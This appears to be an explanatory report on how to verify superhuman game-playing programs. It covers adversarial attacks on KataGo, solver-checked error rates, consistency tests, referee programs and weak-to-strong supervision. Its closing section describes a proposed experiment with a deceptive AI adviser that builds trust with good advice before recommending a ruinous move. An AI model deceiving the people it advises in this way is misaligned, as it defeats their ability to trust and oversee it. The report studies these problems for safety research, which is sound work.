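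He may well be right that someone who tries the familiar attack today will lose. The original adversary was also losing in May 2023, before it received more training. Finding out whether a new version is safe requires training a new adversary against it.

### Shin Jinseo's match in July 2026

Shin Jinseo beat KataGo twice with a two-stone head start. Morse says Shin did not use the cyclic attack in the match, but thinks he could have tried it.

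The three games took place on 17, 19 and 21 July. Before the match, 이 (2026), in *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, reported that Shin would have five hours per game plus a 30-second overtime period, while KataGo would have to move within 20 seconds. Shin said that beating AI without a handicap was now impossible and that three stones would probably favour him, so he chose two. Yangcheng Evening News adds that KataGo had to stop computing during Shin's turns.

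According to 김 (2026), in *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승*, the Go platform Tygem set up a system that ran KataGo on four consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards. Shin lost the first game to KataGo, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

The reports disagree about komi. 김 writes that KataGo received 18.5 points, which would have cancelled almost all the value of the two stones. Morse says it received half a point. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes 18.5 points as Shin's lead at the start of the third game, when his estimated chance of winning was as high as 99%. Shin would not have had that lead if KataGo had received 18.5 points of komi, so Morse's figure is almost certainly right.

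The score is still surprising. Morse says that professionals win only about 10% of their two-stone games against FineArt, a program run by Tencent. With that chance in each game, Shin would win at least two of three only about 3% of the time. But the FineArt games are casual, with one minute per move, while Shin had hours to think, a strong incentive and a different opponent. Three games are also too few to measure his chances precisely, since two wins are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

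KataGo may not have been using its best settings for a handicap game either. Its handicap mode uses what KataGo learned from games in which it searched more than its opponent, so it plays aggressive moves that a weaker player may be unable to refute. Morse thinks this mode was off or turned down, although a strange third move in the first game made him suspect otherwise. Shin said after the match that KataGo's pursuit of perfection could be a weakness because it doesn't gamble when behind, which is what one would expect with the mode off. The sponsors have discussed a match next year with handicap mode on and KataGo allowed to compute during the human's turns, which would show how much these settings mattered.

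PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published in September, states that on 21 July Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo. This is wrong. Shin himself had won two days earlier and, more importantly, Pelrine had beaten KataGo repeatedly by 2023 without taking a handicap, sometimes while giving one.

After the second game, 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, made the narrower claim that Shin was the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap. The earlier wins came on Go servers and in experiments, so they don't contradict this. Shin also beat KataGo differently from Pelrine, by playing well throughout the game with a modest head start. Because of that head start, his wins are not evidence that a human can match KataGo on even terms.

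### Human judgement and hostile results

The cyclic attack is a problem for the view that results should replace human judgement. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and amateurs had used it constantly as an opponent and for analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Someone who looked only at KataGo's results against ordinary opponents would have had no reason to suspect it.

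Go players learn early to check whether a surrounded group can escape or has enough liberties, and anyone who did so before move 189 would have correctly told KataGo to save its ring. KataGo's estimate was badly wrong despite its excellent record, so dismissing the human's criticism because KataGo is stronger would have been a mistake.

People didn't find the flaw unaided, however. The convention was centuries old, and they had years to look at KataGo's games, but the positions hardly ever came up until an adversary rewarded only for winning produced them reliably. Human experts could then see what was wrong and explain it.

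The results also settled whether KataGo understood rings, which commentary could not have done. A beginner-level program captured the ring and won 97% of 1,000 games, so KataGo's supporters could not reply that it saw something its critics had missed. If a teacher had merely said in 2021 that KataGo didn't understand rings, they could reasonably have given that reply, as people had learned to do after move 37.

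Further games, against an opponent trained to find weaknesses, showed that it was a mistake to trust results against the usual opponents. Repeated losses to one adversary prove that a strategy has a serious weakness, but repeated wins prove only that this adversary didn't find one. The repaired versions of KataGo, for example, beat the old adversary and then lost to its successor.

### Whether to call KataGo superhuman

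Some people think programs with weaknesses like this shouldn't be called superhuman. A post on the forum LessWrong, "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs", argued this on the grounds that strong human players beat the strongest programs. Pelrine's win rate of over 90% makes it hard to say that KataGo plays better than any human in every sense.

Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman, because they use the word to mean strength against ordinary opponents. By that definition they are right, since the best player in the world considers an even game unwinnable and took two stones to make the match competitive. A player that beats nearly everyone else is still the strongest even if one opponent has found a way to beat it.

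Morse goes further and finds these attacks rather uninteresting. He compares hunting for KataGo's mistakes to looking for mistakes in Shin's games, and points out that the developers can train KataGo on whatever someone finds. He has a point. Nobody can play millions of training games against a human professional who never adapts, but someone who could might find a strange strategy that beats the professional too.

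A professional who lost a large ring of stones would probably notice why and defend differently in the next game. The KataGo in these experiments was frozen, so it could lose the same way repeatedly. It also made mistakes that beginners avoid, which is why Tseng and colleagues propose a separate standard, that a program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would not. KataGo fails this standard even though its average play is far better than any human's.

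Morse also believes that a perfect player could gain at most about 14 points against KataGo, the value of one full stone, and probably no more than about seven. He could be right despite the adversary's success, because he is imagining a perfect player who plays correct moves without knowing what KataGo will get wrong. The adversary plays many bad moves that a perfect player would punish, because they lead to a position that KataGo misjudges. KataGo could therefore be close to perfect in the kinds of games that good players play and still lose almost every game to a very weak player.

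"Superhuman" accurately describes KataGo's strength in ordinary play. The term is misleading if taken to mean that no human can beat the program, or that a human who criticises one of its moves must be wrong.

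## How strong programs do where perfect play is known

In some smaller games, and in certain endings of chess and Go, researchers can check a program's moves against perfect play. They give the program a position and look up whether its move kept the position's value. Nobody can check Morse's guess that KataGo plays within about seven points of perfection on the full Go board.

### Counting the moves that change the result

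The usual test starts with positions whose values a solver or tablebase has proved. Researchers leave out lost positions, where no move can make the result worse, and sometimes positions where every legal move leads to the same result. They count a mistake whenever the program's move turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

Some studies also count a move as an error if it wins more slowly or by a smaller margin than the best move. Their error rates are higher, so percentages from different studies often can't be compared directly.

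Researchers can also have the program play whole games against a perfect opponent, starting from openings whose result under perfect play is known. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* counts a game as an error if the program does worse than that result. This is a harder test than choosing single moves, because the program can't recover against a perfect opponent after a move that worsens the result it can get.

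The same paper tests value functions separately. A program can do badly on one test and well on the other. For example, a program that overrated every position by the same amount would have inaccurate estimates but would still rank its moves correctly.

### Awari

Awari is a traditional African game in which players move 48 stones around a board with two rows of six pits, and whoever captures more than 24 stones wins. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) computed the values of about 889 billion positions and found that the game is a draw. They then used the resulting database to check eight games that two world-class programs, Marvin and Softwari, had played against each other at the 2000 Computer Olympiad.

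Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, though people had expected both programs to play almost perfectly. Some of the errors were in the programs' stored opening moves, as early as the third move.

Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it led to fewer captures than the best move, even if the result stayed the same. Their annotations also give the score with perfect play after each wrong move, so readers can count the mistakes that changed the result.

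| | Marvin | Softwari |
|---|---|---|
| Moves played | 194 | 194 |
| Wrong moves | 34 | 26 |
| Wrong moves that changed the result | 15 | 15 |
| Match score | 4.5 | 3.5 |

By the looser standard, both programs were right about 92% of the time. Marvin won the match despite making more wrong moves. In the last game, which decided the match, Marvin made 13 wrong moves and Softwari 12. Three of Marvin's mistakes gave up a winning position, but each time Softwari soon made a losing mistake too.

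The close match score did not show how far both programs were from perfect play. Romein and Bal estimated that either program would lose to their database by about 27 stones to 21.

### Chess endings

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela Chess Zero on every nontrivial chess ending with three or four pieces. They compared an early network with a much stronger one, each with and without search. The table shows the percentage of moves that changed the result, combined across the six four-piece endings, which contain 20.6 million test positions.

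| | Network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early network, rated 1717 | 10% | 0.83% |
| Strong network, rated 3062 | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endings and 714 in the four-piece ones, or about one in every 29,000 positions. Over half of those mistakes were in endings where each side had a king and a pawn.

The strong network did worse on rare kinds of position. In queen against rook endgames, only 3.4% of the test positions were draws. Without search, the network made a mistake in 2% of the drawn positions but only 0.15% of the won ones. Drawn positions may also have been rarer in its training games, but Haque and colleagues didn't count how often each kind came up.

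Search usually corrected the network's mistakes, but sometimes it replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn two squares, but moving the king to b3 only draws.

The network's move predictor gave the winning pawn move a probability of 35.6%, against 34.8% for the king move. But its value function rated the position after the king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105. The search relied on those ratings and chose the king move at every setting up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 simulations it had looked far enough ahead to confirm the win, and from 2,700 onward it chose the pawn move.

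In another position, the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. Haque and colleagues examined only a few mistakes this way, and longer searches eventually fixed them.

A program could get a perfect score on their test without winning the game. It could keep a won position won on every move but make no progress, and then have to accept a draw under the fifty-move rule.

Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two programs on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela's in 1.32% and 1.07%. They also set both programs to an Elo rating of 2850, far below their full strength, so these figures are a poor guide to how often either program errs in a real match. When they allowed a search of 400 positions in four of the endings, both programs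 made far fewer mistakes.

The tests without search found some odd weaknesses. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Stockfish failed to keep the win in 2,388 of about 932,000 positions. The pawn was under attack in 87% of those failures, and a human would usually take it.

Five-piece endings remain harder. Haque, Husna and colleagues sampled about 830,000 positions with a queen and a rook against a queen in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*. The drawn positions were much harder for Leela to play than the won ones, although more search again helped a lot.

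### Go endings

Researchers can't build the kind of endgame tables for Go that they build for chess, because a Go board fills up as the game goes on, while a chess board loses pieces. But they can solve some late Go positions. Near the end of a game, safe stones often divide the board into regions that don't affect each other. An exact solver can work out the value of each region, then compare what a move in each one would gain. If one move gains more than all the others, it is the best move. If the gains can't be ranked, the solver searches the remaining candidates.

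In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endings. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so losing even one point turns the win into a loss.

The team also tested slightly redrawn versions of the problems, positions from the solver's perfect games against itself, and simplified versions of one problem. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a move that kept the result.

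| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Redrawn problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets were much easier, partly because many of their positions had four to ten winning moves, while the original problems had only one or two.

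KataGo then played against the solver from 120 of the positions from perfect games, taking the winning side each time. It won 109 (90.8%) and lost 11. When the solver took the winning side, it won all 120. The paper says KataGo examined 500 positions per move in these games, while the slides for a talk by Müller say 100.

Winning a game takes several correct moves in a row, so a program that chose correctly in 98.3% of single positions can have a success rate of only 90.8%. If each move independently has a 98.3% chance of being correct, the chance of getting six right is about 90%.

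More search didn't reliably help on the hard problems. When Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. The weak network improved more steadily, but still solved only about 60% of the original problems at 102,400 visits.

In the problem labelled C.3, White's only winning move is K1, on the bottom edge of the board. KataGo's search failed as follows:

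1. The network gave K1 a probability of about 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%.
2. The search began by examining several of these moves. One losing move, J13, started with a high probability but looked worse as the search continued.
3. K1's rating rose for a while and then fell. KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at only about 30–34%, although White had a certain win, and rated K1 no better than the losing moves.
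4. After 25,600 visits, almost all the search was going to another losing move, F11.
5. The researchers extended the search to more than 200,000 visits, but KataGo never chose K1.

Husna and Müller found that KataGo made mistakes in Go endings with long corridors, where it had to compare moves that gained almost the same amount. It often preferred a simple capture that was worth slightly less. Looking further ahead didn't help because KataGo's value function also misjudged the positions that followed.

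In another problem, KataGo found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. This time it rated both the winning and the losing moves highly.

Unlike the mistakes in the cyclic attack, these didn't depend on an opponent trained to exploit KataGo. They were errors in ordinary counting, but most were probably small. A one-point error would not have changed the result of a game that KataGo was winning by ten points.

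### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, July 2026) reports the harshest results. Kong, Ram and Yu used AlphaZero's standard method to train programs on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board, which removes that square and every square below it and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left corner loses.

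The team recorded 60 self-play games each for Connect Four and two Chomp boards. By their standard, all 180 games contained mistakes. In Connect Four, 78.5% of the moves matched the solver's choice. The program kept the win in 60.9% of winning positions on the 9×10 Chomp board and in 47.4% on the 10×11 board.

Chomp has no draws, and the solver didn't rate faster wins as better, so every recorded mistake in Chomp turned a won position into a lost one. The Connect Four figure is harder to interpret because its solver rates faster wins and slower losses as better, so a move could count as a mistake even though it kept the result.

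Kong and colleagues don't say how many of the Connect Four mistakes changed the result, but they give the solver's scores for one complete game. Eight of its 39 moves were wrong by their standard. Three of these only sped up a loss or delayed a win, and the other five changed the result:

| Move | Player at fault | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | win became loss |
| 10 | second | loss became draw |
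| 11 | first | draw became loss |
| 14 | second | loss became draw |
| 22 | second | draw became win |

The first player eventually won, as happens with perfect play. Someone who knew only who won this game and that Connect Four is a first-player win would have seen nothing wrong.

Other games contained similar mistakes. Across the 60 Connect Four games, the solver found 814 positions that were lost for the player to move. That player still won from 117 of them, or 14.4%.

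These programs had very little training. The Connect Four program learned from 14,000 games and the Chomp programs from 7,000 each, while AlphaGo Zero's first run used 4.9 million. Kong and colleagues call the play strong, but they tested it against solvers and didn't report matches against strong players. Their results are good evidence about small programs trained briefly, but weaker evidence about the limits of AlphaZero's method.

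In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero programs of many sizes to play Connect Four and used an exact solver to check the programs' value estimates. The larger networks' estimates were closer to the true values, and the largest programs approached optimal play.

The choice of test positions also mattered. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) tested Connect Four networks on positions from games of random moves. Larger networks chose better moves in these positions, but their value estimates hardly improved. The positions probably differ a lot from those the networks were trained on.

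### What the proofs of checkers and Othello confirmed

Programs made estimates about checkers and Othello before researchers solved the games, and those estimates mostly matched the proofs. Edax searched each position for ten seconds or more, and all 2,587 of its estimates that Takizawa used in his Othello proof were correct.

This is strong evidence that Edax's search evaluates early positions well, although those positions aren't a random sample of the nearly three million it evaluated. Takizawa also suspects that Edax's basic evaluation, before any search, has large systematic errors in positions that rarely come up in real games.

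The checkers team used the program Chinook's estimates to decide what to prove first. In *Solving Checkers*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues describe how this worked for an opening called the White Doctor, in which Black starts with a serious disadvantage. They first assumed a position was won if Chinook scored it as better than a lead of one and a quarter pieces, and lost if Chinook scored it as worse than a deficit of the same size. They then raised the threshold step by step until they had replaced every assumption with a proof.

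The provisional proof took a month, and the complete proof took more than a year. The opening was a draw, as human analysts had believed. The team also compared their results with 428 positions analysed in a standard checkers book and found no disagreement about who should win.

Chinook's estimates were still "occasionally wrong" about individual positions. A program can make such errors and be right about the opening because many errors don't affect the opening's value. If a player has three drawing moves and the program misjudges one of them, the position is still a draw. *Checkers Is Solved* similarly argues that a wrong value in the proof itself, 40 plies from the start, would be very unlikely to change the value of the whole game.

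So programs could be right that chess is a draw and still make losing mistakes. In awari, for example, people correctly expected the game to be a draw but were wrong about which opening moves keep it drawn.

### How far the results apply to whole games

These error rates don't measure how often KataGo or Stockfish makes a mistake in a normal game. Husna and Müller's 22 problems come from a book of difficult puzzles, and in each one a one-point mistake loses the game. The chess studies counted each possible position once, including many that would rarely come up in a real game. They also allowed very little search, and in a real match the programs may have tablebases that give the correct result in these endings.

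It isn't clear whether programs make more mistakes in endings or in earlier positions. An opening position leaves far more to calculate, and a search from it can rarely reach the end of the game. But Neumann and Gros found that their Connect Four networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common positions came earlier in the game and took the solver longer. A program may have seen the standard opening positions millions of times and never seen a particular ending, so tests on endings could understate how well it plays the opening.

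A small error rate can still matter over a whole game. If a program made one result-changing mistake in every 1,000 moves, independently of its other moves, it would make at least one such mistake in about 6% of games in which it played 60 moves.

The tests show that a program can beat everyone without playing perfectly. KataGo beats professionals, but it chose losing moves in positions that a solver could win.

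A program could make such mistakes and still play perfectly from the normal starting position if its games never reached the positions it misjudges. Kong and colleagues found an example after adding the solver's preferred moves to a Chomp program's training. On the 10×11 board, the new program made no mistakes in 60 games from the starting position. When they gave it positions reached by random moves, it chose correctly in only 29 of 35.

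*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* points out that when strong chess and Go programs play against themselves from the normal starting position, White wins some games and Black wins others. Perfect play would give every game the same result, so the programs must be making mistakes in some of them.

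## Ways to check a strategy when no solution exists

A program must be making mistakes if both colours win from the same opening, because a position has only one value. This check needs no solver, and researchers have built more systematic tests on the same idea. They have also used a second program as a referee, trained strong programs on a weak judge's answers, taught a program's ideas to people, and proposed having programs argue with each other.

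### Contradictions in a program's evaluations

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for cases where a program contradicts itself. If f(x) is the program's output on an input x, their rule is:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

P is a relation between inputs that a person can check, and Q is a relation that must hold between the correct answers whenever P holds. Q should therefore also hold between the program's answers. In chess, P could be "these two positions are mirror images" and Q could be "these two evaluations are equal", so a person can check the program without knowing the value of either position.

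If the evaluations differ, the program is wrong about at least one of the positions, by at least half the difference. For example, two mirror-image positions have the same true value, so if their evaluations are 0.6 apart, at least one must be off by 0.3 or more, though the check doesn't show which.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero with four rules. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win).

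- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change that player's prospects.
- Recommended moves: playing the move that Leela rates best should not change them much either.
- Position mirroring: if White and Black exchange setups and the other colour is now to move, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- Board transformations: without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters.

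The team took middlegame positions from master-level games for every test except board transformations, which needed artificial positions without pawns. Leela examined 400 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often its two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

| Test | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
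| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A win and a draw are 1 apart on this scale, so a difference above 0.5 is serious. Differences that large occurred for about 120 of the 400,000 recommended moves. Board transformations look worst partly because the team tried seven rotations and reflections of each position and recorded the largest difference.

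One of the worst failures came from a master-level game. Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move it gave Black a 0% chance, because White could now checkmate. Either Leela had badly overrated Black's position or the rook move ruined a good one. Fluri and colleagues call the move a blunder. Even a novice who couldn't suggest a better move could see that the two evaluations are inconsistent.

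More search removes these contradictions, but slowly. When Leela examined eight times as many positions per move (3,200 instead of 400), the share of recommended moves with a difference above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. The trend is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each further doubling of the search should remove roughly the same fraction of the remaining contradictions.

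Searching for failures is more efficient than sampling positions at random. Fluri and colleagues started with 1,000 random positions without pawns, kept the ones that produced the largest contradictions, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes, and repeated this for up to 20 generations. By this time Leela was examining 1,600 positions per move. Random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the search found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. A low failure rate on ordinary positions is therefore weak evidence about the worst ones, as the adversaries trained against KataGo also showed.

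The team also tested two versions of Stockfish, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses features designed by human experts. They adjusted the amount of search until each version scored about 50% against Leela. Both versions gave inconsistent evaluations on all four tests, but at different rates. Mirroring the position changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.9% of cases with the neural network and 0.2% with the hand-designed features. Equally strong programs can therefore differ in consistency. But the version with hand-designed features had to examine about 50 times as many positions to reach the same strength, and the extra search may have made it more consistent.

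Passing all these tests proves very little. A useless program that rated every position as a draw would never contradict itself. A Go program could also misjudge a ring of stones the same way no matter how the board was rotated.

Improving a program's score on one test may not improve its score on others. Fluri and colleagues checked GPT-4's forecasts, where the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1. Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut serious violations of this rule from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise is only five questions out of 104 and may be chance, but there was no sign of a general improvement.

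### Another program as referee

A contradiction doesn't show which move would have been better. The usual way to find out is to use a referee, either a second program or the same program given more time. As in Shin and colleagues' study of Go professionals, the player's loss is the difference between the referee's ratings of the player's move and its own. The referee's move is always the one it rates highest, so no player can do better than a loss of zero, and players reach zero only by choosing moves the referee rates equally highly. If a player finds a better move but the referee rates it lower, the move still counts as a loss.

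When a game has no solution, a program can check a player's moves by estimating how much worse each one is than the best move it finds. The program's own errors matter most when the player is stronger than the program. Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, used this method to rank fourteen world chess champions, using a program called Crafty to evaluate more than 37,000 positions from championship matches. José Raúl Capablanca had the smallest average loss per move. Vladimir Kramnik came first when Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions.

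Crafty searched only 12 plies ahead, and its rating of about 2620 was lower than that of many players it was evaluating. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the study measured which champion played most like Crafty. By this method Crafty would rank first, and much stronger programs would tend to rank below weaker ones. He pointed to a rook capture by Bobby Fischer that Crafty scored as a loss of 0.41 pawns, although it was the only move that led to a clear win. Crafty also scored a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov as a loss of more than two pawns and didn't include it among its 20 best moves.

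Guid and Bratko's reply, published together with Riis's review, was that a weak referee can still put players in the right order. They gave a simplified example in which every position has one best move and n inferior ones. If a player finds the best move with probability p and the referee with probability c, they agree with probability:

p′ = pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)/n

The first term covers positions where the player and the referee are both right. The second covers positions where both happen to choose the same wrong move. If the referee is right 70% of the time and each position has ten wrong moves, players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agree with it in 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of positions. These scores understate each player's accuracy but rank the players correctly, and the player who is as weak as the referee gets no special advantage.

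The formula assumes that the player and the referee make their mistakes independently. If they don't, the order can be wrong. Suppose another player is right 80% of the time, and every mistake it makes is one the referee makes too. This player agrees with the referee in 90% of positions, the 70% where the referee is right and the 20% where both are wrong.

| Player | Finds the best move | Agrees with the referee |
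|---|---|---|
| Perfect player | 100% | 70% |
| Strong player with independent mistakes | 90% | 63.3% |
| Player who shares the referee's mistakes | 80% | 90% |
| The referee itself | 70% | 100% |

The referee ranks itself first and the player who shares its mistakes second, ahead of a perfect player.

For the champions, later work suggests that the choice of program mattered less than Riis feared. Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, using search depths from 2 to 12 plies and three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. Capablanca stayed ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Wilhelm Steinitz, with every program at every depth. The order of champions with similar scores was less stable. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov above Karpov and rated Fischer much more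 favourably than Crafty did. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) had already concluded that a stronger program was unlikely to reverse the order of two players whose scores differed significantly.

This is a good answer to the charge that Capablanca ranked first because he happened to play like Crafty, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all four programs share. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes that quiet players tend to score better by this measure than tacticians who seek difficult positions to improve their chances of winning. Guid and Bratko also warn that Capablanca's positions were comparatively simple.

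A referee's average over thousands of positions is also much more dependable than its evaluation of any single one. Guid and Bratko show a position from a 1914 game that ten programs evaluated at the same search depth. The evaluations ranged from −0.35 to 0.20 pawns, and two versions of Shredder differed by 0.35.

A stronger referee makes fewer mistakes. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) reports that the AI researcher Jean-Marc Alliot later used a strong program on a 640-processor cluster to analyse over two million positions from champions' games. Alliot's figures imply that Magnus Carlsen would have beaten Vasily Smyslov by 57 to 43. But in a drawn position, the best practical move depends on the opponent, as Riis had also argued, so even a very strong referee can't identify it if it ignores the opponent.

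Modern programs are harder to check than human champions, because the program used as a referee has often learned in the same way as the one it checks. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all lost to the trick with the ring of stones, so any of them could have failed to catch another's losing move. Giving the referee more time doesn't make it independent. KataGo still chose losing moves in some of those situations after examining a billion positions. A slower copy of a program is good at catching mistakes caused by too little search, but much worse at catching mistakes caused by the evaluation they share.

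A referee program is better if its design differs from that of the program it checks, and disagreement between the two is useful even if neither is reliable. Both may be right when they choose different moves, but if one rates a position as a certain win and the other as a certain draw, at least one is wrong.

### Training on a weaker judge's answers

For the strongest program there may be no stronger referee, so any judge will be weaker. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether a strong AI model can learn from a weak one's answers and end up better than its teacher. They worked at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family, and one of their tasks was to find the first move in chess puzzles from Lichess:

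1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct solutions.
2. The supervisor answered new puzzles and got some of them wrong.
3. They trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct solutions, to find out how well it could do with perfect teaching.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the perfectly taught model the student had closed:

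share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (perfectly taught model − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles, the student 46% and the perfectly taught model 70%, the student has recovered 16 of the 40 percentage points, or 40% of the gap.

In the chess experiments, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. This is discouraging for supervising a superhuman player, where the gap between supervisor and student is very large. On ordinary language tasks, larger students recovered a larger share, and the largest often recovered more than half.

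In chess, Burns and colleagues got better results by training in smaller steps. The smallest model taught a somewhat larger one, which taught a larger one again, with two intermediate models before the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student instead of levelling off. In preliminary tests, the same method helped only slightly on the language tasks and did not help with predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

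The students also picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. On all the tasks, including chess, the student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 30% of puzzles and the student agrees with it on 50%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 20%.

These experiments are now three years old, and the models weren't superhuman at chess. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports the same pattern for chess puzzles: recovery is high for small gaps and lower for large ones. But its findings match those of Burns and colleagues so closely that they are hard to count as independent confirmation.

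Burns and colleagues could measure success only because the puzzles had known solutions. If a student disagreed with its supervisor about an ordinary middlegame position, nobody could look up whether it had improved on the supervisor's judgment or made a new mistake. One way around this in chess is to have the student and the supervisor play each other. Their experiment is more relevant to tasks where that isn't possible.

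### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

If a program's strange moves reflect real knowledge, human experts might be able to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; earlier version 2023).

Researchers looked for chess concepts in the activity inside AlphaZero's network, representing each as a vector, or list of numbers. They kept the concepts that seemed to be new to human chess and that they could teach to another program. Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles chosen to illustrate these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They scored better on the second set of puzzles than on the first.

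In this study, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores were not independent of AlphaZero. The improvement shows that the grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero's choices in positions they hadn't seen, which means the concepts were clear enough for people to apply. It doesn't show that those choices were right, because if AlphaZero had a consistent blind spot, a grandmaster who learned it would also have scored higher.

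As with KataGo's scores for professionals, the main reason to trust AlphaZero's choices is that it wins its games. A more independent test would be whether grandmasters who had taken the lessons scored better against opponents of known strength, or in endings covered by tablebases. With only four grandmasters, an improvement in game results would be very hard to detect.

People may also be unable to learn some of what makes a program strong. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays chess at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. An expert who checks only the ideas that match human concepts could miss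 much of what the program is doing.

### Advisers who may want the player to lose

All of these checks assume that the program is trying to find good moves. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, propose an experiment without that assumption. A player receives advice from a program that is far better at chess. The program may be trying to help the player win or to make the player lose, and the player knows only the probability of each.

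A deceptive adviser has to recommend moves that look good but turn out to be bad a few moves later, because the player would stop listening if the moves were obviously terrible. A friendly adviser may have trouble persuading the player, because the best move can look like a mistake. For example, a player advised to make AlphaGo's move 37 could reasonably have suspected that the adviser was deceptive.

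Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show when a player can tell whether its adviser is friendly or deceptive. The player opens two of many doors, one at a time, and hears a suggestion before each. One door hides a large prize and another a small one. A friendly adviser names the large prize first. A deceptive adviser would never do this, because nothing it did later could make up for giving the prize away. So if the first suggestion leads to the large prize, the player can trust the second.

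Now suppose another door hides a trap that does far more harm than the prize does good, but only if the player opens it second. The deceptive adviser can give away the prize to win the player's trust, then recommend the trap and still come out ahead, so good advice no longer proves that the adviser is honest. Chess is closer to this second game, since one bad move can undo 20 good ones. But the deceiver takes a risk, because its good advice may give the player a position strong enough to win without further help.

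The researchers suggest training all the players by self-play and finding the lowest probability of a friendly adviser at which the player does better by listening. They would consider it worse news for AI safety if players ignored all advice below a 40% probability than below 20%. To test whether the advice matters, they would have the player choose a move before hearing it, then either keep that move or switch to a recommended one.

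The final results can show which way of handling advice wins the most games, but not whether a particular piece of advice was honest. A player can take a good move from a friendly adviser, follow it up badly, and lose.

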